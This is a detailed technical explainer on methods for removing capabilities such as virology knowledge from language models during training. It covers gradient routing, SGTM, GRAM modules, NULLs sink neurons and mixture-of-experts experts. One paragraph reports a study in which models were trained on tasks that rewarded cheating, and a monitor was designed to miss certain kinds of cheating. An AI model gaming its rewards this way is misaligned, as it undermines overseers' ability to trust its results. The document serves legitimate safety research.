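A larger set of runs varied false negatives and false positives together. Filtering matched SGTM at removing Spanish only when the classifier caught every Spanish story, and SGTM's advantage was greatest when the classifier caught between 40 and 80 percent of them. But filtering preserved English better in most of the runs, especially when the classifier was accurate. A developer with a very good classifier would therefore gain less removal from SGTM and lose more of the capabilities it wants to keep.

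### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

In the second test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, using labels from Wikipedia's own topic classifier. They tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7 percent of the tokens. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. This time they added no artificial labeling errors, because articles the classifier labels as medicine or chemistry may well contain some biology.

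They compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter discarded only articles labelled as biology. The strict filter also discarded those on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the filtered models trained on more text about other subjects.

After ablation, the SGTM model was worse at predicting biology articles than either filtered model. Shilov and colleagues converted the losses into the training compute an unfiltered model would need to predict biology equally well, which was about 1 percent of the full training run for SGTM and 4 to 5 percent for the filters. All three methods therefore removed most of what the model would have learned about biology, and the difference between them is small in absolute terms.

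The methods differed more on the three related subjects. By the same measure, the weak filter reduced performance by the equivalent of losing 7 percent of the computing power, compared with 38 percent for SGTM and 67 percent for the strict filter. SGTM preserved much more medicine and chemistry than the strict filter while removing more biology, but a developer who mainly wants to keep medicine and chemistry would still prefer the weak filter. On general knowledge, the equivalent loss for SGTM was about 5 percent. Repeating the experiment with military topics instead of biology gave similar results.

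SGTM surprisingly produced a higher biology loss than the strict filter, even though the SGTM model trained on all the articles on biology and the three related subjects that the strict filter removed. One explanation is that the forget part also learned biology scattered through articles on other subjects, such as history and geography, which the strictly filtered model could still learn. Another is that deleting the forget part not only removed what the model had learned from biology text but also damaged its ability to predict such text in other ways. Some evidence supports the second explanation, because under fine-tuning the SGTM model at first recovered faster than a comparable model trained with the weak filter. The higher loss should therefore not be attributed entirely to better removal.

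### Absorption

When labels are missing, gradient routing relies on absorption to outperform filtering. Absorption is the tendency of unlabelled forget text to train the forget part of the model, even though that text can change every parameter. Cloud and colleagues coined the term after noticing the effect in several experiments. In one, they trained a 303-million-parameter model and routed a single token, "California", to one entry of the vectors that pass between layers. Afterward, the tokens most closely associated with that entry included Oregon, Texas, Florida and Sacramento, none of which they had routed.

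In their explanation, labelled text first creates features in the forget part that are useful for the wider subject. These features then help to predict unlabelled text on the same subject, which lowers the loss. This leaves less error for the other parameters to correct, so training pushes them less strongly to learn the same features. In the bilingual model, for example, neurons that have learned Spanish verb endings from labelled stories will already predict those endings in an unlabelled one.

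This only works if the forget part is active in the forward pass on unlabelled text. DEMix, a rival method in the children's stories test, gives each kind of data its own MLP and uses only one at a time. It sent unlabelled forget stories through the retain MLP, which then had to learn about forests and trees. When any labels were missing, deleting the forget MLP did not raise the loss on forget stories.

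Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption directly by measuring gradients in their bilingual model. They gave it Spanish and English test stories without masks, as if all were unlabelled, and calculated how strongly each story would change the two parts relative to the size of their parameters. Spanish stories would mostly change the forget part, and English stories the retain part. The forget part also received much larger gradients from Spanish than from English.

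This is what absorption would produce, but the evidence has gaps. The retain part received gradients of similar size from both languages, only slightly larger for English. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the gradients also matters, but they did not study it. They also took these measurements on a model trained with perfect labels. The result therefore shows that a specialized forget part attracts further learning on its subject, but not how that specialization develops when many labels are missing from the start.

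### Measuring leakage

Absorption is never complete, so the retain part still learns something from unlabelled forget text. To measure this leakage, Shilov and colleagues train a series of standard models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish, which shows how low the Spanish loss gets for a given number of Spanish tokens. They then measure the Spanish loss of an SGTM model after ablation and find how many Spanish tokens would give a standard model the same loss. Leakage is that number divided by the number of unlabelled Spanish tokens the SGTM model was trained on.

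In one run, 20 percent of the Spanish was unlabelled, or 144 million tokens. After ablation, the model predicted Spanish as well as a standard model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens:

965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

With SGTM, the retained parameters learned less than 1 percent as much, measured in tokens, as they would have without it. Data filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from every document that the filter misses.

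The earlier example assumed that the blocklist of O'Brien and colleagues would miss about 73,000 dangerous documents. If the same leakage of 0.007 held with a real filter like this one, the retained parameters would learn about as much from those documents as they normally would from 500.

Shilov and colleagues also found that larger models leaked less at every level of missing labels, across models with 8, 18, 34 and 64 million parameters. In the largest, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40 percent of the Spanish text unlabelled. The forget part had the same number of heads and neurons in every model, so its share of the MLP neurons fell from 12.5 percent in the smallest to about 3 percent in the largest. The forget part evidently does not have to grow in proportion to the model, at least in this range.

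This trend would be very valuable if it continued, because larger models can learn more from the few dangerous documents that a filter misses. But 64 million parameters is tiny, and an eightfold range is weak evidence about models thousands of times larger. The larger models also trained for about eight times as many steps on correspondingly more data, including more labelled Spanish, which may have given the forget part more time to specialize. The experiment does not show whether model size or the amount of training reduced the leakage.

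The leakage figures may also be too low. Deleting the forget part can make the model assign unreasonably low probabilities to Spanish words, which raises the loss without removing any more knowledge. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this with a short calibration step in their main results, but not when measuring leakage.

### When the missed text is different

The main weakness of the Spanish experiment is that the missing labels were random. Unlabelled Spanish stories had the same simple vocabulary and grammar as labelled ones, so features learned from one group were bound to help with the other. Real classifiers tend to miss particular kinds of text, such as lecture transcripts if they were trained on scientific papers. If the forget part's features also fail to carry over to this text, the retain part may learn from it instead.

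Later work has not settled this. Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels when training 400-million-parameter models on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code. With GRAM, their method of removable modules, the loss on the removed subjects matched that of an ordinary model 60% of the way through a normal training run (a compute ratio of 0.60), compared with 85% for filtering. This extends the advantage to realistic technical text, but the researchers withheld labels without regard to how hard each passage would be to classify. They attribute the result to absorption but did not test that explanation directly, and their post introducing GRAM lists non-random label errors as an open question.

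Some indirect evidence suggests that absorption can handle systematic gaps in the labels. The 20 virology tokens were a very incomplete set of labels, but the effect extended to other words in the papers. In the Wikipedia experiment, the classifier made natural errors, and SGTM still removed more biology than the filters did. But nobody knows how much biology the classifier missed, so Shilov and colleagues could not measure leakage in that experiment.

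In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models on tasks that rewarded cheating, and used a monitor designed never to catch certain kinds of cheating to label it. In a set of small test environments, routing the cheating that the monitor caught was enough to suppress the other kinds too. This is encouraging, but a model may represent different ways of cheating as one general tendency, which would make absorption easier.

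Facts may be harder to absorb. Suppose an unlabelled document contains the only mention of a particular laboratory technique. The forget part may predict the subject's general vocabulary, but it cannot yet predict the details of the technique, so the second step of the explanation fails and the model still has an error to correct. Some of the new knowledge may go into the forget part, because its neurons are active on such text, but nothing prevents the rest from going elsewhere. The bilingual test could not reveal this problem because it measured average loss on stories full of common words. The problem could matter a great deal for biological weapons, where the danger lies in rare details.

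The choice of subjects also makes the task easier in other ways. Spanish and English share few words, so a network can separate them more easily than dangerous virology and ordinary biology. Biology made up nearly 4 percent of the Wikipedia tokens, and Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that truly dangerous material is probably rarer. A forget part for such material would have fewer labelled examples to learn from. Their models were also too small for a meaningful WMDP score, so the only evidence that the method removed a capability is the models' higher loss on text about the subject.

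### Hopes and doubts about selective modularity

The developers of gradient routing hoped to do more than delete a few topics. *Selective modularity* describes a physics research assistant that can hold a conversation but knows nothing about human society, cybersecurity or its own workings. Data filtering could hardly produce such a model, because almost everything people write contains information about people. The agenda proposes training on all of this text, routing a few central concepts about people to one part of the network, and relying on absorption to draw the rest into the same part. Deleting that part might then leave a model that had benefited from the text but retained little of its information about people.

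An early experiment with images gives some support to the idea that gradient routing can separate capabilities that data filtering cannot. Cloud and colleagues trained a small network to compress and reconstruct handwritten digits. When they trained it only on the digits 0 to 4, its compressed code could still represent 5 to 9 accurately, so filtering had not removed that ability. With gradient routing, they trained on all ten digits and confined each group to its own half of the code. A new decoder trained on one half could then reconstruct only the digits assigned to that half. They also had to add a penalty that pushed the values in the code toward zero, and the agenda warns that such a penalty may make a model worse at its main task.

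The agenda includes doubts about the whole approach. Controlling where a network learns is cruder than training it on how to behave, and the structure needed for safety may reduce performance too much. The properties researchers can build in this way may also do little for safety. Absorption is poorly understood, and nobody knows whether it works for features that differ greatly from the labelled ones. The agenda therefore recommends improving the basic method before putting much work into plans that depend on it.

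One of the more practical hopes for gradient masking is access control, in which trusted users get the full model and everyone else gets the ablated version. Standard SGTM is poorly suited to this. Shilov and colleagues found that their Wikipedia model was weak at biology even before ablation, about as good as an ordinary model after 15 percent of its training. Biology text could change only 64 neurons and one attention head per layer, so the model never learned the subject properly.

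They improved this by reserving 256 neurons and letting biology text also change the MLP output vectors and the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token when it enters the network. The full model then reached the equivalent of 70 percent of normal training on biology, but the ablated version kept the equivalent of 12 percent, more than twice what data filtering left. With this method, giving trusted users a more capable model means leaving more of the capability in the public one.

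## Adding removable modules and sparse masks

Two methods published in 2026 address SGTM's difficulty with access control by letting text on a removable subject train much more of the network. Roland and colleagues add a separate module for each dangerous subject. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) gives each source, which can be as small as one article, its own sparse set of neurons from a shared pool.

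### One module for each subject

GRAM keeps the full-sized MLP in every layer of a transformer and adds several small MLPs beside it. The large one is the core MLP, and the small ones are auxiliary modules, one for each subject. If *h* is the vector that enters the layer, the layer's output is:

*h*ₒᵤₜ = E₁(*h*) + *m*₂E₂(*h*) + … + *m*ₙEₙ(*h*)

E₁ is the core MLP, which is always on. Each other term is an auxiliary module, and its *m* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Unlike a mixture of experts, GRAM has no router. During training, the label on the text determines which module is on, and at deployment the developer decides. The core MLP, the attention heads and the embeddings form the shared weights, which every version of the model uses.

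Each training batch contains either general text, which Roland and colleagues call core data, or text on one of the dangerous subjects. On a virology batch, the core MLP and the virology module make the prediction together. The virology module always learns from the result, and the shared weights learn from it only some of the time. On a core batch, the shared weights always learn, and occasionally a randomly chosen module takes part and learns as well. Three settings control this procedure:

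| Setting | What it controls | Value in the 800-million-parameter run |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary spread | The share of dangerous-subject batches that also update the shared weights | 0.5 |
| Core robustness | The share of core batches in which a random module takes part | 0.2 |
| Auxiliary factor | How often a subject comes up in training, relative to its share of the data | 3 (4 for Lisp code) |

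### Reading a compute ratio

Raw losses are hard to compare across subjects and model sizes, so Roland and colleagues convert them into compute ratios. They train a baseline, a standard transformer, on all the data and measure its loss on each subject about 100 times along the way. A smooth curve through these points gives the training step *s*(ℓ) at which the baseline reached any loss ℓ. For another model,

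compute ratio = *s*(the model's loss) / *s*(the baseline's final loss)

The 800-million-parameter baseline trains for roughly 23,600 steps. If a model without its virology module predicts virology papers as well as the baseline did at step 14,160, its compute ratio for virology is 14,160 / 23,600, or 0.60. A developer wants a ratio near 1 for general text and for subjects whose modules are switched on, and a low ratio for subjects whose modules are switched off.

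A low compute ratio can mean a fairly small difference in loss, because loss falls slowly late in training. Suppose loss is proportional to the number of steps raised to the power −0.1 and ends at 2.5. Halfway through the run, it would be 2.5 × 2^0.1, or about 2.68. A model with a compute ratio of 0.5 would then give the correct token only about 16 percent less probability than the baseline.

The ratio also compares a finished model with a baseline in the middle of its run, when the learning rate is still high. Someone who planned a shorter run would lower the learning rate before the end and get a better model from the same number of steps. A ratio of 0.60 therefore overstates how much training from scratch it would take to match the finished model.

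### Switching story topics on and off

The first test of GRAM used two million synthetic children's stories, each labelled with one of 48 topics. Roland and colleagues gave modules to the first four topics in alphabetical order (alien encounters, bygone eras, cultural traditions and deadlines) and treated the other 44 as core data. They compared a single GRAM model of about 26 million parameters with five filtered models, one trained on the core stories alone and four each trained on the core stories plus one topic.

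GRAM's compute ratio, averaged over the same five capability profiles, was 0.95 on topics switched on and 0.77 on topics switched off. The filtered models had ratios of 0.96 and 0.78. On the core stories, GRAM's ratio was 0.94 and the filtered models' was 0.96.

The effect also appears in the models' writing. One test story opens with a boy, Samuel, waking to a strange whirring sound outside. With the alien module on, the GRAM model continued the story with a small glowing alien in the yard. With the module off, it wrote about tiny robots working in the fields. The filtered model also wrote about a robot.

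The researchers then increased the number of topics with modules from 4 to 20 while keeping the total amount of text on those topics fixed. Retained topics stayed at about 0.9 and removed topics between about 0.65 and 0.74, so the modules still separated the topics, at least in simple stories.

### How much reaches the shared weights

An auxiliary spread of 0.5 means that half of the virology batches in the 800-million-parameter run updated the shared weights as well as the virology module. Virology was also sampled at three times its share of the data. The virology set holds about 40 million tokens, so the model trained on roughly 120 million tokens of virology, counting repeats, and about 60 million of these updated the shared weights. The baseline, which has no isolation, went through the set once, so by this count GRAM's shared weights had more virology training than the baseline's.

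GRAM therefore lets the shared weights learn from virology data. If the researchers are right, it relies on absorption, since the virology module is active whenever the shared weights learn from that data. Nothing in the design prevents virology knowledge from ending up in the shared weights, so experiments are needed to measure how much does.

The results of the story experiment depended heavily on the auxiliary spread. The compute ratio on removed topics was 0.69 with a spread of 0 and 0.89 with a spread of 1, where every batch updates the shared weights. The main test used a spread of 0.3 and scored 0.77, close to the filtered models' 0.78. This match is partly a result of choosing the right spread. A higher spread also made the model better at core stories (0.97 instead of 0.90) and at the topics that were switched on (1.04 instead of 0.88), so stronger isolation weakens the model on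 material it is meant to keep.

A spread of 0 gives a lower ratio than filtering, which is odd because a filtered model has never seen the removed topics. Some of the difference must come from damage. As with SGTM, this damage could hide knowledge that leaked into the shared weights. Fine-tuning the ablated model is a better check for leaked knowledge, and under a limited attack GRAM held up about as well as filtering.

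When modules never took part in core batches, the compute ratio on core stories was 0.98 with all modules off but only 0.87 with one on, because the module disturbed predictions on text it had never learned from. At moderate core robustness settings, the ratio was about 0.93 in both cases. When a module took part in every core batch, the shared weights came to depend on having one, and the ratio with all modules off fell to 0.79.

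### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

In the main experiment, which used real text, Roland and colleagues trained 800-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, code and general scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects. For virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, the text came from research papers. The fourth subject was code in Lisp, which is rare enough to stand in for a company's private codebase. The general papers had the same format as the specialist ones, so a model could not get better at virology just by learning what a paper looks like.

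One GRAM model came close to five separately filtered models on general text, retained subjects and removed subjects. With the virology module on, the model reached a compute ratio of about 0.98 on virology. Deleting a module mostly affected specialist vocabulary. In an example the researchers chose, a sentence about dormant herpes infections, the loss rose on words such as "latency" and "viral" and hardly changed on ordinary words.

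With all four modules on, the model predicted virology as well as it did with the virology module alone, even though training never used more than one module at a time. This supports the claim that four modules give sixteen capability profiles, although the experiments cover only six of them: no modules, each module alone, and all four together. A developer can also switch a module partly on by multiplying its output by a number between 0 and 1. Raising that number steadily improved performance on the module's subject and did not change performance on general text.

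Published virology papers are a closer stand-in for dangerous knowledge than children's stories, but virology is still a broad subject with a recognizable vocabulary. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that some subjects may be too entangled to separate cleanly.

### Larger models and the anomaly at five billion parameters

Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, to see whether the method still works in larger models. They increased the training data with model size, from about 1 billion to 99 billion tokens, and kept the four subjects at 1 percent of the core data. At each size, they compared GRAM with a model trained on only core data and virology.

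The compute ratio on removed subjects fell as the models grew, by about the same amount for GRAM and for filtering. The researchers think this is because a small model mostly learns general features of language, which it can learn from any text. A large baseline goes on to learn virology itself, which a filtered model cannot pick up from other subjects. However, the baseline also improves with size, and Roland and colleagues note in their post on GRAM that larger models are still better in absolute terms at the removed subjects.

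At 5 billion parameters, GRAM's result for retained virology jumps above both the trend and filtering. This seems to be due to a change in the training procedure. Large training runs add up the gradients from several small batches before each update. In the smaller GRAM models, all the batches behind one update followed the same rule about which modules take part and learn. This made the modules learn poorly, so the researchers compensated with an auxiliary factor of 3 or 4. The 5-billion-parameter run fixed the problem by mixing different kinds of batch in each update and keeping their gradients separate. But the researchers didn't lower the auxiliary factor, so the virology module got more training than intended.

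A check at 200 million parameters supports this account. With an auxiliary factor of 1, the new procedure raised GRAM's ratio on retained subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 and left the ratio on removed subjects almost unchanged (0.70 and 0.69). The anomaly therefore has little effect on the evidence on removal, but it weakens the evidence on retention because the largest model used a different procedure from the six smaller ones. There was also only one run at each of the two largest sizes, and 5 billion parameters is far below the size of a leading model.

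### Adapters on a filtered model

GRAM's closest competitor is much simpler. A developer trains a model on filtered data, freezes it, and then trains a small add-on for each dangerous subject. Roland and colleagues use LoRA adapters (the name stands for low-rank adaptation), which adjust a weight matrix *W* by adding the product of two thin matrices:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

In the 800-million-parameter model, each of the MLP's matrices has 1,600 × 6,400 entries, or about 10.2 million. With a rank of 128, *B* and *A* together have 128 × (1,600 + 6,400) entries, or about 1 million, so each adapter is a tenth the size of the matrix it adjusts.

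If the labels are correct, this gives a stronger guarantee than GRAM does. Removing the adapter restores the frozen model exactly, and that model never trained on the subject. In the main experiment and across all seven model sizes, adapters came about as close to filtering as GRAM did. The story experiment separated the methods more clearly:

| Method | Core stories | Topics switched on | Topics switched off |
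|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering (five models) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

The adapters' lower ratio on removed topics is not really an advantage, because their base model was also worse at core stories. All the methods except filtering had the same total training budget, so training the adapters left less time to train the base model.

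GRAM did clearly better when modules were combined. Switching on all four adapters at once lowered performance on every subject, whereas GRAM's modules combined without loss. The researchers do not know why. The add-on's architecture probably does not explain the differences between the methods. In a test with 100-million-parameter models, replacing the small MLPs with adapters made little difference, and whether they were trained during pretraining or afterward mattered more.

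In the other situation, labels are missing. With half the labels missing, adapters scored 0.85 on removed subjects, no better than filtering, while GRAM scored 0.60. An adapter cannot help here because the base model has already learned from the unlabelled virology text, so the developer has no separate module to delete that contains this knowledge. GRAM switches on every module for unlabelled text and lets the whole model learn from it. Its general performance was slightly lower than with filtering (0.96 against 0.99).

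This is the best argument for GRAM over the simpler method, but the test covered only half of what access control requires. To get good results, the researchers had to shrink each module from 10 percent of the baseline MLP's size to 1.25 percent, and they measured the model only with all modules off. It is unknown whether such small modules, trained on so much unrelated text, would still give a trusted user good performance on virology.

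A developer with accurate labels who needs only one subject at a time could reasonably choose adapters. Roland and colleagues caution that their setting favoured adapters, because the dataset for each dangerous subject was small and an adapter may not have enough capacity for what a model learns from a much larger one. GRAM is still a research method, and Anthropic had not applied it to any production model when the researchers published it in July 2026.

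### DEMix and the need for a shared core

DEMix, the weakest method in the table, is a precursor of GRAM. *DEMix Layers* (Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) replaced every MLP in a transformer with eight equal-sized experts, one for each kind of text, such as medical papers, court opinions or Reddit comments. The attention heads and embeddings trained on all the text.

Gururangan and colleagues tested removal by disabling one expert at a time in their smallest model and comparing the result with a model trained without that kind of text. On medical papers, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was 12.4 with the expert, 18.6 without it, and 21.9 in the model trained without medical papers. Disabling the expert therefore raised the loss about 70 percent as much as leaving the papers out of training did. They warned that the model may not have fully forgotten the removed text, because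 the attention heads and embeddings are shared.

Roland and colleagues say DEMix did so badly on the stories because it has no core MLP that is always on. Each expert has to learn basic English for itself, and an expert for a rare subject has little text to learn it from. This explains the poor results on the four small topics, but not why DEMix also scored only 0.25 on the core stories, whose expert had 44 of the 48 topics to learn from. The comparison may therefore be unfair to DEMix in some other way.

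### A mask for each source

Modules suit a handful of subjects but would not work for a developer who may have to remove any one of millions of documents, for instance after a copyright or privacy complaint. Ghosal and colleagues designed natively unlearnable language models (NULLs) for that case.

The method divides the neurons in each MLP into two groups. In the Wikipedia model, 500 backbone neurons are active on all text, while each article uses only 100 of the 8,000 sink neurons. The article's title seeds a pseudo-random number generator that picks those 100, so the same article always gets the same selection, called its mask. In the formula for an MLP, applying the mask means multiplying each neuron's term by 1 or 0.

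Two articles have few sink neurons in common. Each of the first article's 100 neurons has a chance of 100 in 8,000 of also belonging to the second, so the expected overlap is:

100 × 100 / 8,000 = 1.25 neurons

There are more than 10²³⁰ possible masks, so each of the roughly six million articles in the training data has its own combination of sink neurons. But each neuron is shared by an average of 75,000 articles (6,000,000 × 100 / 8,000).

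### Why facts settle in the sinks

NULLs do not block gradients, so when the model trains on an article, both the backbone and the article's sink neurons can learn from it. It is therefore not obvious why facts should end up in the sinks.

Suppose that only one Wikipedia article mentions a minor painter's birthplace, so the model trains on this fact once per pass. Training on the other articles then gradually overwrites what the backbone learned about the painter. Each sink neuron is active on only one article in 80, so it retains much more. When the article comes up again, the sinks already help to predict the fact, so the loss is lower and the backbone learns less from it. The backbone does retain a fact that appears in many articles, however, because each one reinforces it.

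Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) worked out this mechanism in *Memorization Sinks*, a method for stopping models from memorizing repeated passages word for word. To observe it, they trained a small model with one particular story repeated every 40 steps. In an ordinary model, the loss on that story fell each time the story appeared and rose again in between. With sink neurons, the swings were smaller and the loss stayed lower. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, switching off the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones, which is useful but far from complete removal.

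The same work found two problems with strict gradient masking, in which repeated stories updated only one group of neurons and all other stories updated only the rest. The model generalized worse than an ordinary one even before any neurons were deleted, because most of its neurons could not learn from the repeated stories. Deleting the reserved neurons then did further damage, which grew as training went on, because they had always been active and the other neurons had adapted to them. GRAM's settings address both problems, since auxiliary spread lets the shared weights learn from every subject and most core batches run without any module.

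### Removing one article from Wikipedia

Ghosal and colleagues' main test of NULLs used a one-billion-parameter model that they trained on seven passes through Wikipedia. They turned sentences from the articles into fill-in-the-blank questions and measured a truth ratio, which is the probability the model gives to the correct answer divided by the average probability it gives to plausible wrong ones, adjusted for length. A ratio above 1 counts as knowing the fact. They removed an article by switching off its sinks and switching on those of the most similar other article.

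Truth ratios barely changed for facts that appear in several articles, but most fell close to zero for facts found only in the removed article. Some of the latter stayed high, but a model retrained without the article could also answer those questions, presumably by inferring the answers from related articles. NULLs lost the facts that the retrained model lacked and kept the ones that model could infer, as an oracle should. Two post hoc methods tested on single articles damaged related knowledge about as fast as they removed the target.

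This precision suits a publisher with a copyright claim, but it works poorly for dangerous knowledge. If three papers describe the same laboratory technique, the technique counts as shared knowledge, and removing one paper will leave it in place. A developer worried about virology would have to treat all virology text as one source from the beginning.

### Removing the Harry Potter books

Ghosal and colleagues tested a source of that kind in a second experiment. They trained another one-billion-parameter model on web text and the seven Harry Potter books. They sorted the web text into 5,000 clusters by meaning, gave each cluster a mask, and treated the books as one more cluster. For comparison, they trained a model of the same size on the web text alone.

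With the Harry Potter sinks off, the model matched the retrained one in its loss on the books and its truth ratio on 200 questions about them. Given the first words of the series, it described a city council meeting, whereas with the sinks on it mentioned Hogwarts and Dudley. Using an automated search to find prompts that made the model reproduce text from the books was about as hard as with the retrained model, and relearning was similarly slow. On four general benchmarks, the NULLs design averaged 56.0 percent and a standard transformer 55.5 percent.

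Harry Potter is an easy target in one respect, because the books are full of invented names that rarely occur elsewhere. Their text therefore overlaps less with the rest of the data than dangerous virology does with ordinary biology. But the experiment does show that sinks can hold a whole body of related text, not just the details of one article.

### Switching off and deleting

These experiments switched sinks off without changing any weights. That is enough for a company that runs the model on its own servers, but it offers no protection once the weights are public. The weights still contain the knowledge, and anyone who knows the name of the source and the masking procedure can work out which neurons to switch on.

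The developer can instead permanently set the source's sink neurons to zero, an option that Ghosal and colleagues describe but do not test. Deleting one source this way should do little harm, because each other source would lose an average of only 1.25 of its 100 sink neurons. But each deletion removes 1.25 percent of the remaining sink neurons, so after 55 deletions about half the pool would be gone (0.9875⁵⁵ ≈ 0.5), along with about half the sink neurons of every article the developer meant to keep. Permanent deletion from NULLs is therefore practical for a few large sources but not for thousands of small ones. GRAM avoids this problem because its modules share no neurons.

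*Learn to be Unlearned* describes a related method, clustered gradient routing, which sorts training data into clusters by meaning and divides the model's parameters into blocks. A small router directs most of the learning from each cluster to one block, while the forward pass still uses the whole model. To remove something later, the developer applies an ordinary post hoc unlearning method to the relevant block instead of deleting it. On two standard unlearning benchmarks, this produced about as much forgetting as existing methods, with less damage to the rest of the model. One advantage over GRAM is that nobody has to decide in advance which subjects are dangerous. But because the last step is still post hoc unlearning, there is little reason to expect the removal to withstand fine-tuning as well as deleting a module does.

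### Instruction tuning and unforeseen requests

The GRAM and NULLs experiments used only pretrained models, which simply continue text. Commercial models also go through instruction tuning, which teaches them to answer requests, and usually reinforcement learning. Both groups of researchers list the effect of this later training as an open problem. Roland and colleagues say it could either strengthen or weaken the separation.

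If the developer tunes a GRAM model with the virology module on, the shared weights may learn virology from the examples, which could weaken the separation. The model may never learn to use the module when answering questions if it is off during tuning. For NULLs, the developer would also have to decide which sinks to switch on for an example that belongs to no source in the pretraining data.

The other gap concerns removal requests that nobody planned for. GRAM can remove only the subjects that have modules. With NULLs, a developer could switch off thousands of articles together to cover a new subject, but whatever those articles have in common will be stored in the backbone, and that probably includes most of the subject. Ghosal and colleagues tested only removals that matched a source they had defined before training, and they leave other removals to future work. Prompts that draw on several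 sources raise a similar difficulty, because the model activates only the sinks of the source most similar to the prompt.

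## Using the experts of a mixture-of-experts model

A mixture-of-experts model already has parts that a developer could delete, even without GRAM's modules or SGTM's reserved neurons. If a few experts in each layer held most of the model's knowledge of virology, the developer could delete them after training. Whether this would work depends on how the router divides text among the experts.

### Top-K routing

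In each layer, the router gives every expert a score for the current token. The K experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs using weights based on the scores:

*y* = Σᵢ *g*ᵢ Eᵢ(*x*), where *g*ᵢ = exp(*r*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*r*ⱼ)

Here *r*ᵢ is the score of expert *i*, Eᵢ(*x*) is its output, and both sums cover only the K chosen experts. Suppose that a layer has four experts, that K is 2, and that the token is "virus":

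| Expert | Score | Weight | Weight after the developer deletes expert A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.73 | (deleted) |
| B | 1.0 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 0.38 |
| D | −1.0 | 0 | 0 |

After the deletion, B and C process the token. The model still makes a prediction, and it loses knowledge about viruses only if B, C and the rest of the network lack it.

### Do routers sort text by subject?

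Ordinary training does not reward a router for sorting text by subject, and the commonly added load-balancing loss, which pushes the router to use all experts about equally, may even discourage it. When Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) tried training without this loss in *OLMoE*, the router in the first layer initially sent every token to the same expert, and most of the other experts stayed unused. But they suspect that the loss also keeps experts from specializing. Their final model has 64 experts per layer and uses eight for each token, so with equal use each expert would process one token in eight. Dangerous virology makes up a far smaller share of the training text, so an expert that handled it would also have to handle a lot of other text.

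Some experts in that model did favour particular kinds of text. One expert in the first layer processed nearly all the tokens from scientific papers, though it would have processed only 12.5 percent if the router had used all experts equally. The router spread ordinary web text much more evenly across the experts. In Mixtral, another mixture-of-experts model, routing was close to even for every source of text.

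This is weaker evidence of a "science expert" than it seems. The researchers measured what share of scientific tokens reached the expert, but a developer who wants to delete it also needs to know what share of the expert's tokens were scientific. The experts in a middle layer seem to specialize by vocabulary as much as by subject. One handles religious words, another family terms, and another units of measurement such as GHz, which are common in scientific papers and probably in code. Deleting the expert for units would harm the model's performance on both.

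*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) sets a stricter standard: a domain expert should both receive text on its subject and produce output that makes the subject's words more likely. Even the routing requirement is hard to meet. *RouterInterp* (2026) reports that in a newer model, most experts received text from a given source no more often than that source's share of all text would predict. Each expert may cover many narrow, unrelated subjects, which average out when researchers compare broad sources, or the sources may be the wrong categories to compare. If the first explanation is right, deleting an expert would remove small parts of many subjects.

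Specialization is easier to find at the level of neurons. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) counts the neurons exclusive to each domain and calculates whether a domain's share of these neurons is higher than usual in any expert. For every domain and layer tested, some experts were enriched in this way. But an enriched expert can still mostly serve other domains. If virology had 5 percent of all exclusive neurons and 15 percent of those in one expert, the expert would be enriched threefold, yet 85 percent of its exclusive neurons would serve other domains. Removing it would do a lot of damage to those domains and still leave much of the virology elsewhere in the model.

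### Rewarding separation without labels

A developer might try to get cleaner divisions by rewarding separation during training. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, did this with ordinary layers, which they divided into clusters of neurons. They define the clusterability of a weight matrix *W* as the share of its squared weights that connect neurons in the same cluster:

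C = Σ(same cluster) *W*ᵢⱼ² / Σ(all) *W*ᵢⱼ²

C is about 0.5 for two random clusters. The researchers' clustering algorithm raised it to only 0.6 in an ordinary image classifier, so the two clusters were still closely connected. They then trained models to minimize L − λC, where L is the usual loss and λ sets how much separation counts.

The clusters became separate but did not specialize more than those in ordinary models. In the image classifier, one cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognizing trucks, but clusters in a model trained without the extra term also specialized by class. A one-billion-parameter Gemma language model, fine-tuned on chemistry questions, showed hardly any specialization by type of question with or without the term, and it performed worse with it. The method's one benefit was that the part of the image classifier needed to recognize a given class became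 smaller. Without the term, that part had 61 percent more parameters on average.

This is likely because C depends only on the connections between neurons and contains no information about subjects, so each cluster can learn a little of everything. Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned their language models instead of training them from scratch, and they note that specialization might exist at a finer or coarser level than they tested. Still, the result is a good reason to decide in advance which text trains which expert.

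### One expert for each dataset

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) trains separate experts on different owners' data, so that organizations can contribute to a shared model without handing over their data. It starts with a seven-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens of public text. Each data owner then builds a model with two experts in every layer, both copied from the public model's MLP. The owner trains one copy on their own data and keeps the other frozen, along with the attention heads. Because every new expert is trained alongside the same frozen one, the experts can later work together. Without this coordinated training, average performance in a four-expert version fell from 46.7 to 38.8 percent.

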